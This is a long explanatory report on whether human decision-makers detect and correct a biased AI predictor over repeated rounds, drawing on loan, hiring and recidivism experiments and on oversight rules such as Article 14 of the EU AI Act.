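# Can people detect and correct a biased AI predictor over repeated rounds?

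## What a biased predictor is and how a human-AI team is scored

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use software to predict how a case will turn out, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a defendant will offend again. Usually the software only advises and a person makes the final decision, so the two form a human-AI team. An AI or algorithm is a biased predictor when its errors fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. Experiments have tested whether the person in such a team can learn to notice the bias over repeated rounds and correct for it, and their results conflict.

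Many rules assume that people can detect and correct a biased predictor. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement in the decision. Green reads all of them as treating the human as quality control against mistaken or biased predictions, but he thinks the research shows that people mostly cannot do this.

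Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to the *Article 14* entry on the AI Act Documents site. In the United States, a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola's (2026) opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

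Whether a person has corrected a predictor depends on how we define an error and what we compare the person with. One small predictor is enough to illustrate both points.

### The loan predictor and its errors

Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, a working paper, had business students judge 100 loan applications with an AI's advice to help them. The applications came from LendingClub, a lending company, and since LendingClub had funded the loans, the researchers knew which ones had gone bad. They split the loans at random into two invented groups, Purple and Orange, with 25 good and 25 bad loans in each. Then they set the AI's predictions so as to discriminate against Purple. These are the results of its advice:

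| | Purple | Orange | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good loans approved (true negatives) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Good loans rejected (false positives) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Bad loans approved (false negatives) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Bad loans rejected (true positives) | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In lending, "reject" is the positive decision because a lender screens for bad loans much as a doctor screens for disease. A false positive is a good loan rejected, which hurts an applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a bad loan approved, which costs the lender money.

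The false positive rate is the share of good loans that the predictor rejected. Purple had 25 good loans and the predictor rejected 15, so its rate was 15/25, or 0.6. Orange's was 5/25, or 0.2. The false negative rate is the share of bad loans that the predictor approved, which was 5/25 (0.2) for Purple and 15/25 (0.6) for Orange. The predictor was therefore three times as likely to reject a good Purple applicant as a good Orange one, and three times as likely to approve a bad Orange applicant as a bad Purple one.

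The error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of one kind of error. Here it is 0.4 for both false positives and false negatives. Luong and colleagues subtract Orange's rate from Purple's for false positives and Purple's from Orange's for false negatives, so a positive gap always means bias against Purple.

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, regardless of the kind of error. The predictor was right about 60 of 100 loans, 30 good and 30 bad, so its accuracy is 60%. The approval rate is the share of loans the predictor advises approving, regardless of whether they turn out good or bad. It was 30% for Purple loans (15 of 50, 10 good and 5 bad) and 70% for Orange loans (35 of 50, 20 good and 15 bad).

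### Measures of bias that disagree

This predictor is right about 30 of 50 Purple applicants and 30 of 50 Orange applicants, so comparing its accuracy across the two groups would not reveal the bias. Most of its 20 errors on Purple applicants are refusals of good applicants, while most of its 20 errors on Orange applicants are loans to bad ones.

Another measure, advice reliability, takes the perspective of the person receiving the advice. It is how often a given piece of advice, such as "reject", turns out right. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that error rates are calculated from the algorithm's decisions among cases with the same outcome, while reliability is calculated from the outcomes among cases with the same decision. The predictor said "reject" for 35 Purple loans, of which 20 were bad, so the advice was right 57% of the time. It said "reject"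 for 15 Orange loans, of which 10 were bad, so the advice was right 67% of the time. Its "approve" advice was right 67% of the time for Purple loans and 57% for Orange loans.

Luong and colleagues also built an unbiased predictor for comparison, with 5 false positives and 5 false negatives in each group. The table below shows both predictors. The error rates and the overall accuracies of 60% and 80% come from the working paper. The accuracy for each group and the last three rows were calculated by dividing the paper's counts and do not appear in any source.

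| | Biased: Purple | Biased: Orange | Unbiased: either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False negative rate | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Approval rate | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| "Reject" is right | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| "Approve" is right | 67% | 57% | 80% |

So a gap of 40 points in error rates becomes a gap of about 10 points in reliability. This affects whether a person can catch the bias, because a loan officer knows the advice but not the outcome when she decides, so she can act only on reliability.

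It also limits what she could do with the knowledge if she had it. Suppose she learned that the predictor was unfair to Purple and responded by approving every Purple loan it rejected. She would rescue 15 good applicants and let through 20 bad loans, and her accuracy on Purple would fall from 60% to 50%. "Reject" is still right more often than not for a Purple applicant. An officer who cared only about accuracy, and who could not judge a loan application for herself, would do best to follow the biased predictor every time. Improving on it takes some ability to tell the 15 wrong rejections from the 20 right ones. (This too is arithmetic on the table of counts.)

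The best-known quarrel over algorithmic bias turned on the same pair of measures. COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims held, and that given the second the first was bound to be true in some degree. The four quantities hang together in one equation:

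FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions ("high risk" or "reject") that are correct. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that actually reoffends or defaults. In the data Chouldechova used, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

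The loan numbers fit the equation. Half of the loans in each group were bad, so the first factor is 1. For Purple, PPV is 20/35, so the second factor is 0.75 and the product is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. For Orange, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a predictor can meet the main fairness measures together when the groups have equal base rates. The groups here have equal base rates, and the unbiased loan predictor meets all the measures. The researchers added the bias against Purple. A defender of the biased predictor could not argue, as Northpointe could, that a difference between the groups made some imbalance unavoidable.

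The measures can differ even when base rates are equal. If the predictor treated Orange as before but rejected 10 good and 20 bad Purple loans, two-thirds of its rejections would be correct in each group. An officer who tallied how rejections turned out would see no difference between the groups, but the false positive rate would be 0.4 for Purple and 0.2 for Orange.

### Person alone, AI alone, and the team

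A team's rates are calculated the same way, with the person's final approvals and rejections in the table instead of the predictor's advice. A final decision that goes against the advice is an override. A team that never overrides has the same score as its predictor, so any difference between the team's score and the AI's comes from overrides.

A human-AI team's score means little without a baseline, and the two obvious baselines are the person working alone and the AI working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for cases where the team beats the person alone, and "synergy" only for cases where it beats both.

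One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed shows that a human-AI team can beat people working alone without beating the AI. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from an AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In a bird-identification task, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81%, and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

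Hotel reviews are closer to the usual case. The 2024 review measured differences in units of the spread between results (a statistic called Hedges' g). It found that teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review that AI agents carry out and update, found much the same in its run of 26 October 2026. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, and fell short of the better performer by 0.35 in the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so it is at best indirect evidence about a predictor like the one for loans. Results vary widely between experiments in both reviews.

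A human-AI team can make larger errors on average than either member alone, or smaller errors than both. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) illustrate this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* with a hypothetical doctor who grades the severity of a disease and is off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm that is off by 0.5. If the doctor relies more on her own judgement for the kind of patient she grades badly, and more on the algorithm for the kind it grades badly, her average error with its help is 0.79. If she instead relies more on whichever is better for each kind of patient, the error is 0.53. It drops to 0.45, below both, only if the two also have more sharply different strengths.

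Accuracy and bias are scored separately, and a team can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In the scenario that ends at 0.45, the difference in error between the two kinds of patient is 0.80 for the doctor and 0.60 for the algorithm, but 0.02 for the team. Donahue and colleagues also construct a case in which the team is again more accurate than either member, but the difference between the best-served and worst-served patients is slightly larger, at 0.84 for the team compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the algorithm.

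They also prove that if the team's error in each group lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's, a team with synergy does no better than the unaided person in at least one group. If the team did better than the person in every group, the algorithm would also have to be better than the person in every group. The algorithm alone would then do at least as well as the team in every group, so there would be no synergy.

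### Dilution, anchoring and feedback

A team's bias can fall even if no one has noticed the bias. Donahue and colleagues show that a person who gives the algorithm's advice the same weight in every case can never achieve synergy, because the team's average error is then a weighted average of the two members' average errors and must lie between them. A gap in error rates is averaged in the same way.

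A hypothetical loan officer working without advice gets 35% of good loans and 35% of bad loans wrong in both groups, so her accuracy is 65% and her error-rate gap is zero. If she is then given the biased predictor and tosses a coin for each loan to decide whether to take its advice or use her own judgement, her false positive rate becomes 0.475 for Purple (the average of 0.6 and 0.35) and 0.275 for Orange (the average of 0.2 and 0.35). The gap is 20 points, half the predictor's. Her accuracy is 62.5%, better than the AI alone but worse than her 65% without it.

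This is dilution, a fall in bias that occurs because the person ignores some of the advice regardless of its content. It needs no skill, because an officer who judged loans no better than chance would halve the gap in the same way, though accuracy would fall to 55%.

Anchoring is the pull towards a figure or recommendation that one has seen. Luong and colleagues take the idea from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work on judgement under uncertainty, and expect an anchored loan officer to drift towards the predictor's view of Purple applicants. Anchoring and dilution can describe the same result. The coin-tossing officer has a gap of 20 points when she works with the AI. This is half the AI's own gap of 40, so her team has diluted the bias, but her unaided decisions had no gap, so working with the AI has also made her biased. An experimenter who ran only one of these comparisons would find only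 one of the two effects, which explains part of the disagreement between published experiments.

To do more than dilute the predictor's bias, a person needs something to learn from. Outcome feedback is information about the right answer, given after a decision. In the loan experiment, participants received it after every ten loans, for the loans they had rejected as well as those they had approved.

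A working bank, however, sees whether a loan is repaid only if it makes the loan, which is called selective feedback. Statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a decision system with data that the system itself produced. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses its usual name, the selective labels problem. If a bank had followed the biased predictor on all 100 loans, it would have learned the outcomes of only the 50 it approved, including 20 bad loans, 15 of them to Orange borrowers. It would not have learned that 20 of the applicants it turned away, 15 of them Purple, would have repaid. The only indirect clue in its records would be that Purple borrowers repaid somewhat more often than Orange borrowers (67% against 57%), which might lead a careful analyst to ask whether Purple applicants had faced a stricter test.

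People may also detect a bias implicitly, meaning that they act as if they had noticed it but cannot report it. Luong and colleagues interpret their participants' behaviour this way. Implicit detection differs from dilution in which advice people override. Someone who merely dilutes overrides "reject" as often for Orange as for Purple, whereas someone who has detected the bias, consciously or not, should override "reject" more often for Purple. The expected difference is small, because even an officer who caught every one of the predictor's mistakes would overturn 43% of its Purple rejections and 33% of its Orange ones.

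## The view that people learn to correct a biased predictor

Luong and colleagues ran the loan experiment to find out what happens when people work with a biased predictor repeatedly and see the results each time. They conclude that people adapt. In their account, participants implicitly detected the bias, changed how they decided, and ended up making less biased and more profitable decisions than the AI.

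### Pay, feedback and repetition

A loan officer whose pay depends on being right loses money each time she copies one of the predictor's mistakes. If she learns after each batch which loans went bad and how often the predictor was right, she can see that copying it lowers her pay, and with enough batches she has time to try another approach. Luong and colleagues base this argument on rational choice theory, which assumes that people act to get as much as they can of what they want. They argue that a person who wants to maximise her earnings will do so whatever her own prejudices. She doesn't need to care about fairness, because the predictor's bias lowers her income.

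Luong and colleagues predicted that teams would improve relative to the AI over the rounds, whether or not the AI was biased. They based this on studies of factories, which found that organisations get better at a process just by repeating it. Economists call one version of this the Horndal effect, after a Swedish ironworks where productivity kept rising without new investment. Luong and colleagues call it exposure.

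Because of the research on anchoring, they also predicted that teams with a biased predictor would show larger error-rate gaps and make less profit than teams with an unbiased one. So someone who holds this view can accept that biased advice sways people, while claiming that people who earn more by being right, and who see how their decisions turned out, will correct for the bias enough to beat the predictor.

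Two experiments from 2019 seemed to contradict this view. In one, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other they guessed people's ages and rated their beauty. In both, people made more biased decisions with a biased AI than without it. Luong and colleagues object that participants made all their decisions in one run and got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance, so neither experiment could have detected an effect of exposure. Each also used only one AI, which left no way to compare the effects of more and less biased advice.

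### How the loan experiment worked

The participants were 72 business undergraduates at a large university in the United States, more than half of them in their second year. Thirty-five worked with the biased predictor and 28 with the unbiased one. Another nine worked with the biased predictor and had extra time. None of the participants knew that the experiment had several versions.

Participants met over Zoom in groups of 2 to 16 for 60 to 75 minutes. The experimenter asked them to imagine they were loan officers at a traditional retail bank who had to approve good applications and reject risky ones. Each participant then judged 100 loans in ten rounds of ten.

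Each round had three stages. The participant first saw a table of ten loan applications, with details such as the applicant's occupation, income and outstanding debt, and the loan's purpose and size. She approved or rejected each one and rated her confidence from 1 to 100. She then saw the same table with the AI's predictions next to her initial decisions, and could revise her decisions and confidence before submitting them. At the end of the round she learned how the ten loans had performed, what share she and the AI had each got right, and how much she had earned.

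The initial decision commits people to their own judgement before they see the advice, which probably weakens its anchoring effect. Bank officers would not have this protection if the prediction appeared at the top of each file.

Participants had two minutes for the initial decisions (12 seconds per application), one minute for the final ones (six seconds per application) and one minute to look at the results. The nine people with extra time had three minutes, two minutes and a minute and a half, respectively. Luong and colleagues wanted a first indication of whether time affects performance and fairness, but the only separate result they give for this group is how fair its members thought the AI was.

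The researchers labelled the loans Purple and Orange to keep prejudice out of the experiment. People would have reacted differently to names, genders or ethnicities, and the researchers did not want to study those reactions. They assigned the colours at random, so participants could not tell from a loan's colour whether it was good. By chance, the good Purple loans might still have looked slightly worse on paper than the good Orange ones, so even a participant who ignored both the colours and the AI could show a small gap between the two. The results of the teams with the unbiased predictor show roughly how large that gap would be.

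### What the pay-offs rewarded

Everyone received $5 for finishing the session and a bonus that depended on their decisions. In total they earned between $5 and $20, and $10 on average. The bonus for each loan followed this table:

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good loan | +$0.20 | $0 |
| Bad loan | −$0.40 | +$0.20 |

Luong and colleagues set a high penalty for approving a bad loan because they wanted participants to lend like a cautious bank. Approving a good loan earns 20 cents more than rejecting it, and approving a bad loan earns 60 cents less than rejecting it. If p is the probability that a loan is good, approving it earns more on average than rejecting it only when 0.2p > 0.6(1 − p), which means p must be above 75%.

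The calculations in the rest of this part are this report's own, based on the pay-offs and the two predictors' error counts. A participant who copied the unbiased predictor on all 100 loans would earn a bonus of $12, and one who copied the biased predictor would earn $4. Rejecting every application without reading it would earn $10, because half of the loans were bad.

This supports the first step in the argument. Participants with the biased predictor had a strong reason to stop copying it, and the results at the end of each round gave them a chance to notice. Its "approve" advice was right 67% of the time for Purple and 57% for Orange, below the 75% needed to justify following it. The unbiased predictor's "approve" advice was worth following because it was right 80% of the time.

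But the payments rewarded strictness more than even-handedness. Wrongly rejecting a good Purple applicant cost the participant 20 cents in missed earnings, whereas approving a bad Orange applicant left her 60 cents worse off than rejecting them. Copying the biased predictor would have earned her $4 on the 50 Purple loans and nothing on the 50 Orange ones. A participant who cared only about her earnings would therefore have corrected the favouritism towards Orange applicants before the discrimination against Purple ones.

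### How much of the bias reached the final decisions

The table below compares the two predictors with the teams that used them. The figures for the teams are averages over rounds.

| | Biased AI alone | Teams with biased AI | Unbiased AI alone | Teams with unbiased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| False negative gap | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.05 |
| False positive rate, Purple | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
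| False negative rate, Orange | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate, all loans | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| False negative rate, all loans | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The biased advice did shift people's decisions toward its bias. Luong and colleagues compared the two sets of teams in a regression that accounted for differences between rounds and for participants' financial competence, year of study, ethnicity, gender and thinking style. The false positive gap was 8 points larger with the biased predictor, and the false negative gap was 10.4 points larger. Luong and colleagues call this effect anchoring.

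Most of the bias, however, did not reach the final decisions. The predictor's gaps were 40 points larger in the biased version than in the unbiased one, and about a fifth of the extra bias in false positives and a quarter of the extra bias in false negatives carried over (8 and 10.4 divided by 40, a calculation not in the paper). Teams with the biased predictor also made fewer errors of both kinds than the predictor did, while teams with the unbiased predictor made more errors than their predictor did.

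The predictor's favour to Orange affected final decisions more than its discrimination against Purple did. Teams with the biased predictor approved 40% of bad Orange loans, compared with 26% for the other teams, a difference of 14 points. They rejected 34% of good Purple loans, compared with 30%, a difference of 4 points. Yet approving bad Orange loans was the more expensive mistake for participants. Luong and colleagues do not discuss this, but it suggests that pay does not fully explain participants' decisions.

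These averages need some caution. A participant saw only a few loans of each kind in a round, so her gap could vary widely between rounds, and the standard deviation of both gaps was 0.43, around three times the average. The statistical tests treat the 63 people's ten rounds as 630 separate observations, and Luong and colleagues mention no correction for each person contributing ten, so the results may look more significant than they are. Their analysis of the false positive gap also leaves out two of the ten rounds, probably because one colour had no good loans in those rounds and so no false positive rate. The comparison of 0.14 with the predictor's 0.40, which covers all 100 loans, is therefore only approximate.

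Luong and colleagues also compared the teams with the AI round by round. Across all versions of the experiment, the teams' decisions had smaller gaps than the AI's for both kinds of error (p < 0.001).

That still does not show learning, because dilution alone could have narrowed the gaps. Luong and colleagues' claim that people learned therefore depends on the change over time.

### The team against the AI, early and late

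They measured that change mainly in profit. For each round, they calculated the net present value of the loans the team approved, which is the value of the repayments at the time of lending minus the amount lent. They subtracted what the AI would have made on the same ten loans, then compared the first five rounds with the last five.

| Profit per round compared with the AI alone | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 | Reported improvement |
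|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | −$3,012 | +$2,383 | 179% |
| Teams with the biased AI | about −$1,600 | +$4,546 | 383% |
| Teams with the unbiased AI | about −$5,800 | −$2,395 | 59% |

Luong and colleagues do not give the two approximate figures, which are calculated from the reported improvements. The teams with the biased AI improved on their predictor by 383% and the others by 59%, but the gap was proportionally smaller in dollars, at about $6,200 a round compared with about $3,400. The percentage for the biased AI is so high partly because those teams started close to zero.

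Still, the pattern fits the theory. Teams with the biased AI did slightly worse at first than if they had copied it, but they were well ahead of it by the second half. Teams with the unbiased AI also gained on their predictor but never caught up with it, as one would expect if people kept overriding advice that was usually right. The advantage over the AI, in profit and in both gaps, was stronger when Luong and colleagues counted only the last five rounds.

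The improvement in the second half is the best evidence for the view. People who ignored a fixed share of the advice at random would reduce the effect of the bias equally, on average, in every round, so they would have no reason to improve unless the later loans happened to suit them. Luong and colleagues think that participants noticed something they couldn't name, because they trusted the biased AI less than the unbiased one but rated it almost as fair.

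"Ahead" here means a smaller loss, since the average team lost $22,929 a round with the biased AI and $17,165 with the unbiased one. Even with a person correcting the AI, teams that used the biased one lost $6,036 a round more than teams that used the unbiased one, after allowing for participants' characteristics. Luong and colleagues sensibly conclude that firms should also reduce the bias in the predictor, since less bias in the AI led to less bias in the final decisions.

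A defender of the view could add that the students were poorly placed to learn because they had a few seconds for each application and no professional experience. They also saw how often the AI had been right overall, which does not reveal the bias. Professionals with more time might do better. In other respects the conditions were unusually favourable, since participants got complete outcome feedback within minutes and each decision affected their pay.

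Luong and colleagues call the sessions pilots, and samples of 35 and 28 people are small for a general claim about how people work with biased AI. Their September 2021 working paper does not seem to have been published in a journal, but their work on incentives and the quality of the AI came out in *Information and Management* in June 2026.

### Incentives and the quality of the AI

*Man-Machine Collaboration in Organizational Decision-Making* (Luong, Kumar and Lang, 2019), which also used loan applications, qualifies the optimistic view. It found that whether a firm benefits from collaboration between people and AI depends on both a high-quality AI and organisational practices that suit it, and that the two could not be separated.

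Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reported an experiment in which participants had money at stake. Human-AI teams could achieve synergy only under certain conditions, one of which was that the AI was accurate enough. When it was not, people did better working alone.

People may well do better without a predictor that is right 60% of the time when chance is 50%. If so, the teams in the bias study could have beaten the biased AI and still done worse than the same students would have done without an AI. Luong and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the study had no group that worked without an AI and they do not report how good the initial decisions were.

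We can also learn little from the bias study about which of the three ingredients caused the improvement, because all the participants had the same pay-offs, feedback and number of rounds. Testing whether pay for accuracy matters would require comparing people who receive it with people who do not, and testing feedback would require withholding the results from some participants. Luong and colleagues write that firms can benefit from pairing people with biased algorithms if they provide repeated interaction, timely feedback and suitable incentives. This accurately describes the conditions in which their participants improved. Saying that those conditions caused the improvement would be a stronger claim, and the evidence that organisational practices matter comes mainly from the earlier studies.

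### Loan officers in the field, and advice to firms

A field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University offers some support for this view. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions after being encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, pushing back against the AI led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. Because the participants were real loan officers, the experiment avoids one obvious objection to studies of students. But it tested encouragement to be sceptical, so it is better evidence that people can improve on an AI when prompted than that they will learn to do so from seeing results.

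Luong offers advice to firms in Warwick Business School's *The AIs have it*. Firms should penalise staff for approving the AI's bad decisions and give them a bonus for good ones. They should show staff how both they and the AI are performing, and allow time for training, practice and adjustment, because the effect is not immediate. Luong thinks that people are an effective means of reducing bias only when they work within a structured framework that is focused on maximising profit. This is a narrower claim than the one behind many oversight rules, since Luong does not suggest that putting a person in the loop is enough. (The article describes the experiment as a comparison of people alone with people helped by an AI, which does not match the design in the working paper.)

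Luong expects the same approach to work in hiring, promotion and access to medical procedures, where decisions also have a good or a bad outcome. The working paper goes further and predicts that people who want to maximise their earnings will learn, to some extent, to overcome both the AI's biases and their own biases about race, gender or religion. The experiment did not test this. Its neutral colours made the results easier to interpret, but they also meant that participants had no prejudice about the applicants to overcome. An experiment with real groups would be needed to find out whether 20 cents a loan, or a banker's bonus, would outweigh a real prejudice.

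The advice also assumes that biased decisions lose money. Luong argues that a lender who turns away good applicants from under-represented minorities loses profit, and accepts that biased decisions might sometimes be more profitable but thinks such cases are rare. The assumption held in the experiment because the researchers gave the two colours equal base rates and added the bias themselves. It is less safe where base rates differ, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. An official who used a score like COMPAS and earned more for each correct decision might have no financial reason to close the gap in error rates between groups, and could lose money by trying.

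## The view that people follow a biased predictor and take on its bias

In other experiments, people who saw biased advice made more biased decisions than people who worked alone, and seeing the advice repeatedly did not correct this. In some of these experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers removed the AI.

The two views overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since the biased predictor also pulled decisions towards its bias in the loan experiment. They differ on whether the pull lasts. Someone who holds the second view expects it to last, either because nothing in the work shows people that the advice is skewed or because they have reasons to follow it anyway.

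### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

In summer 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 706 human resources (HR) professionals and 705 banking professionals in Italy and Germany who work in hiring and lending. The professionals chose between applicants, and some of them had an AI's help while others did not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design and results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

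The applicants were 528 members of the public in the two countries who had each done two tasks earlier that year. In the first, which stood for doing a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the second, which stood for repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and could send back any amount. On average they got 61 sums right and sent back 108 units.

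The researchers trained models on these results to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. "Fair" here means only that the model did not use gender or nationality. Its error rates could still be unequal, because a characteristic such as income can partly stand in for gender. The researchers had first tried software that corrects bias directly, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

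Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. Pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. An HR professional earned 4 units for each sum the applicant had got right, and a banker kept whatever the applicant had sent back.

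The researchers told the professionals about the bias, so the professionals did not have to discover it themselves. People with the generic AI learned that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. People with the fair AI learned that relying on it would keep them from discriminating on those grounds. Both groups also saw a summary of which kinds of applicant their AI preferred.

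Even so, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, though neither influenced them much. When one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them, so the study fits poorly with the claim that people simply do what a machine recommends.

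Weak advice still changed whom people chose. People working alone favoured women over men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI people discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The experiment included people who worked without AI, so it can show that the advice changed decisions, which the loan experiment could not. It probably also shows dilution, meaning that people's decisions were less biased than the AI's advice. A bank that compared its staff only with the AI might therefore be satisfied with their decisions, even if women applying for loans would have been better off without the AI.

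The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people correct a bias that costs them money, because this one did not. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. The generic AI also had higher reported accuracy than the fair one, at 92% against 85% in lending and 91% against 85% in hiring. These figures may be too high for both models, since the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. A banker who cared only about pay had no reason to correct the discrimination. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the bias made the predictor worse, so correcting it could raise participants' earnings.

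That difference limits what the study can show about learning, but not about oversight rules, because a rule against discrimination has to work even when discriminating is profitable.

### What the professionals said about their employers

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each and held two-hour workshops with them. The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, those of their organisation and those of society. They saw their job as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers go along with an AI's discrimination if it serves the organisation's norms and objectives.

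Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common this attitude is, and people may not behave as they say they do. But the interviews suggest that people may follow a biased AI even when they see its bias. A recruiter may recognise that the AI prefers men, suppose that her employer does too, and leave the recommendation alone. Teaching her to detect bias would not help. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, therefore recommends changes to the organisation as well as to the software and individual training.

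The interviewees also complained that they did not learn how their decisions or the AI's had turned out, and they wanted more guidance on when to override it. They were more willing to use AI to analyse data than to guide a decision, and they doubted that it could judge an interview. They saw their own role as assessing the particular case. That belief may explain some of the overriding in the experiment, although overriding did not earn them more money than people earned without an AI.

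### Résumés and racial preferences

In the second hiring experiment, the researchers did not tell people about the bias, and people followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online in the United States to pick candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were high-paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher. The analysis covers 528 people.

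Each participant saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included mainly to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Participants who avoided the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so their choices showed which group they favoured.

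To make the four qualified candidates about equally good, the researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT, had 40 people rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. The candidates' names and their memberships in student and cultural organisations indicated their race.

Participants did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and none from the other. For the moderate version, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking résumés, and made the simulated AI prefer them at the same rate. They reversed the preferences for some participants to test bias in both directions.

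The table below shows how often participants chose mostly white candidates. It sorts the results by the group the AI favoured, while the paper sorts them by whether the advice matched common stereotypes. The AI's rates for moderate bias are rounded averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Participants, well-paid jobs | Participants, badly paid jobs |
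|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or neutral advice, people chose white and other candidates at rates that did not differ significantly. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recommendations. People measurably resisted only severe bias, and even then they favoured the AI's preferred group at least 85% of the time.

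The experiment's main weakness as evidence about correcting errors is that participants had none to correct, since the four qualified candidates were equally good and the AI never recommended the unqualified one. A participant who could not decide between the qualified candidates might reasonably have used the recommendation to break the tie, without choosing a worse person. The experiment therefore does not show what people would have done with plainly bad advice. Close calls are probably common in real hiring, though, and a biased recommendation would do much of its harm there.

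Participants also had little opportunity to learn. Each saw only three sets of recommendations, one with each level of bias. Someone who saw an AI recommend two white candidates for one job could not tell whether it always did so. Only the researchers could see the moderate bias, by adding up the recommendations across hundreds of people. Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

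Participants were paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, regardless of their choices. The researchers told them that the study compared human and AI recommendations and tested whether AI made decisions more efficient. Some participants may not have been very careful, since the researchers dropped 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) in which the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of a mistake in how often the AI recommended each group, which left 1,526.

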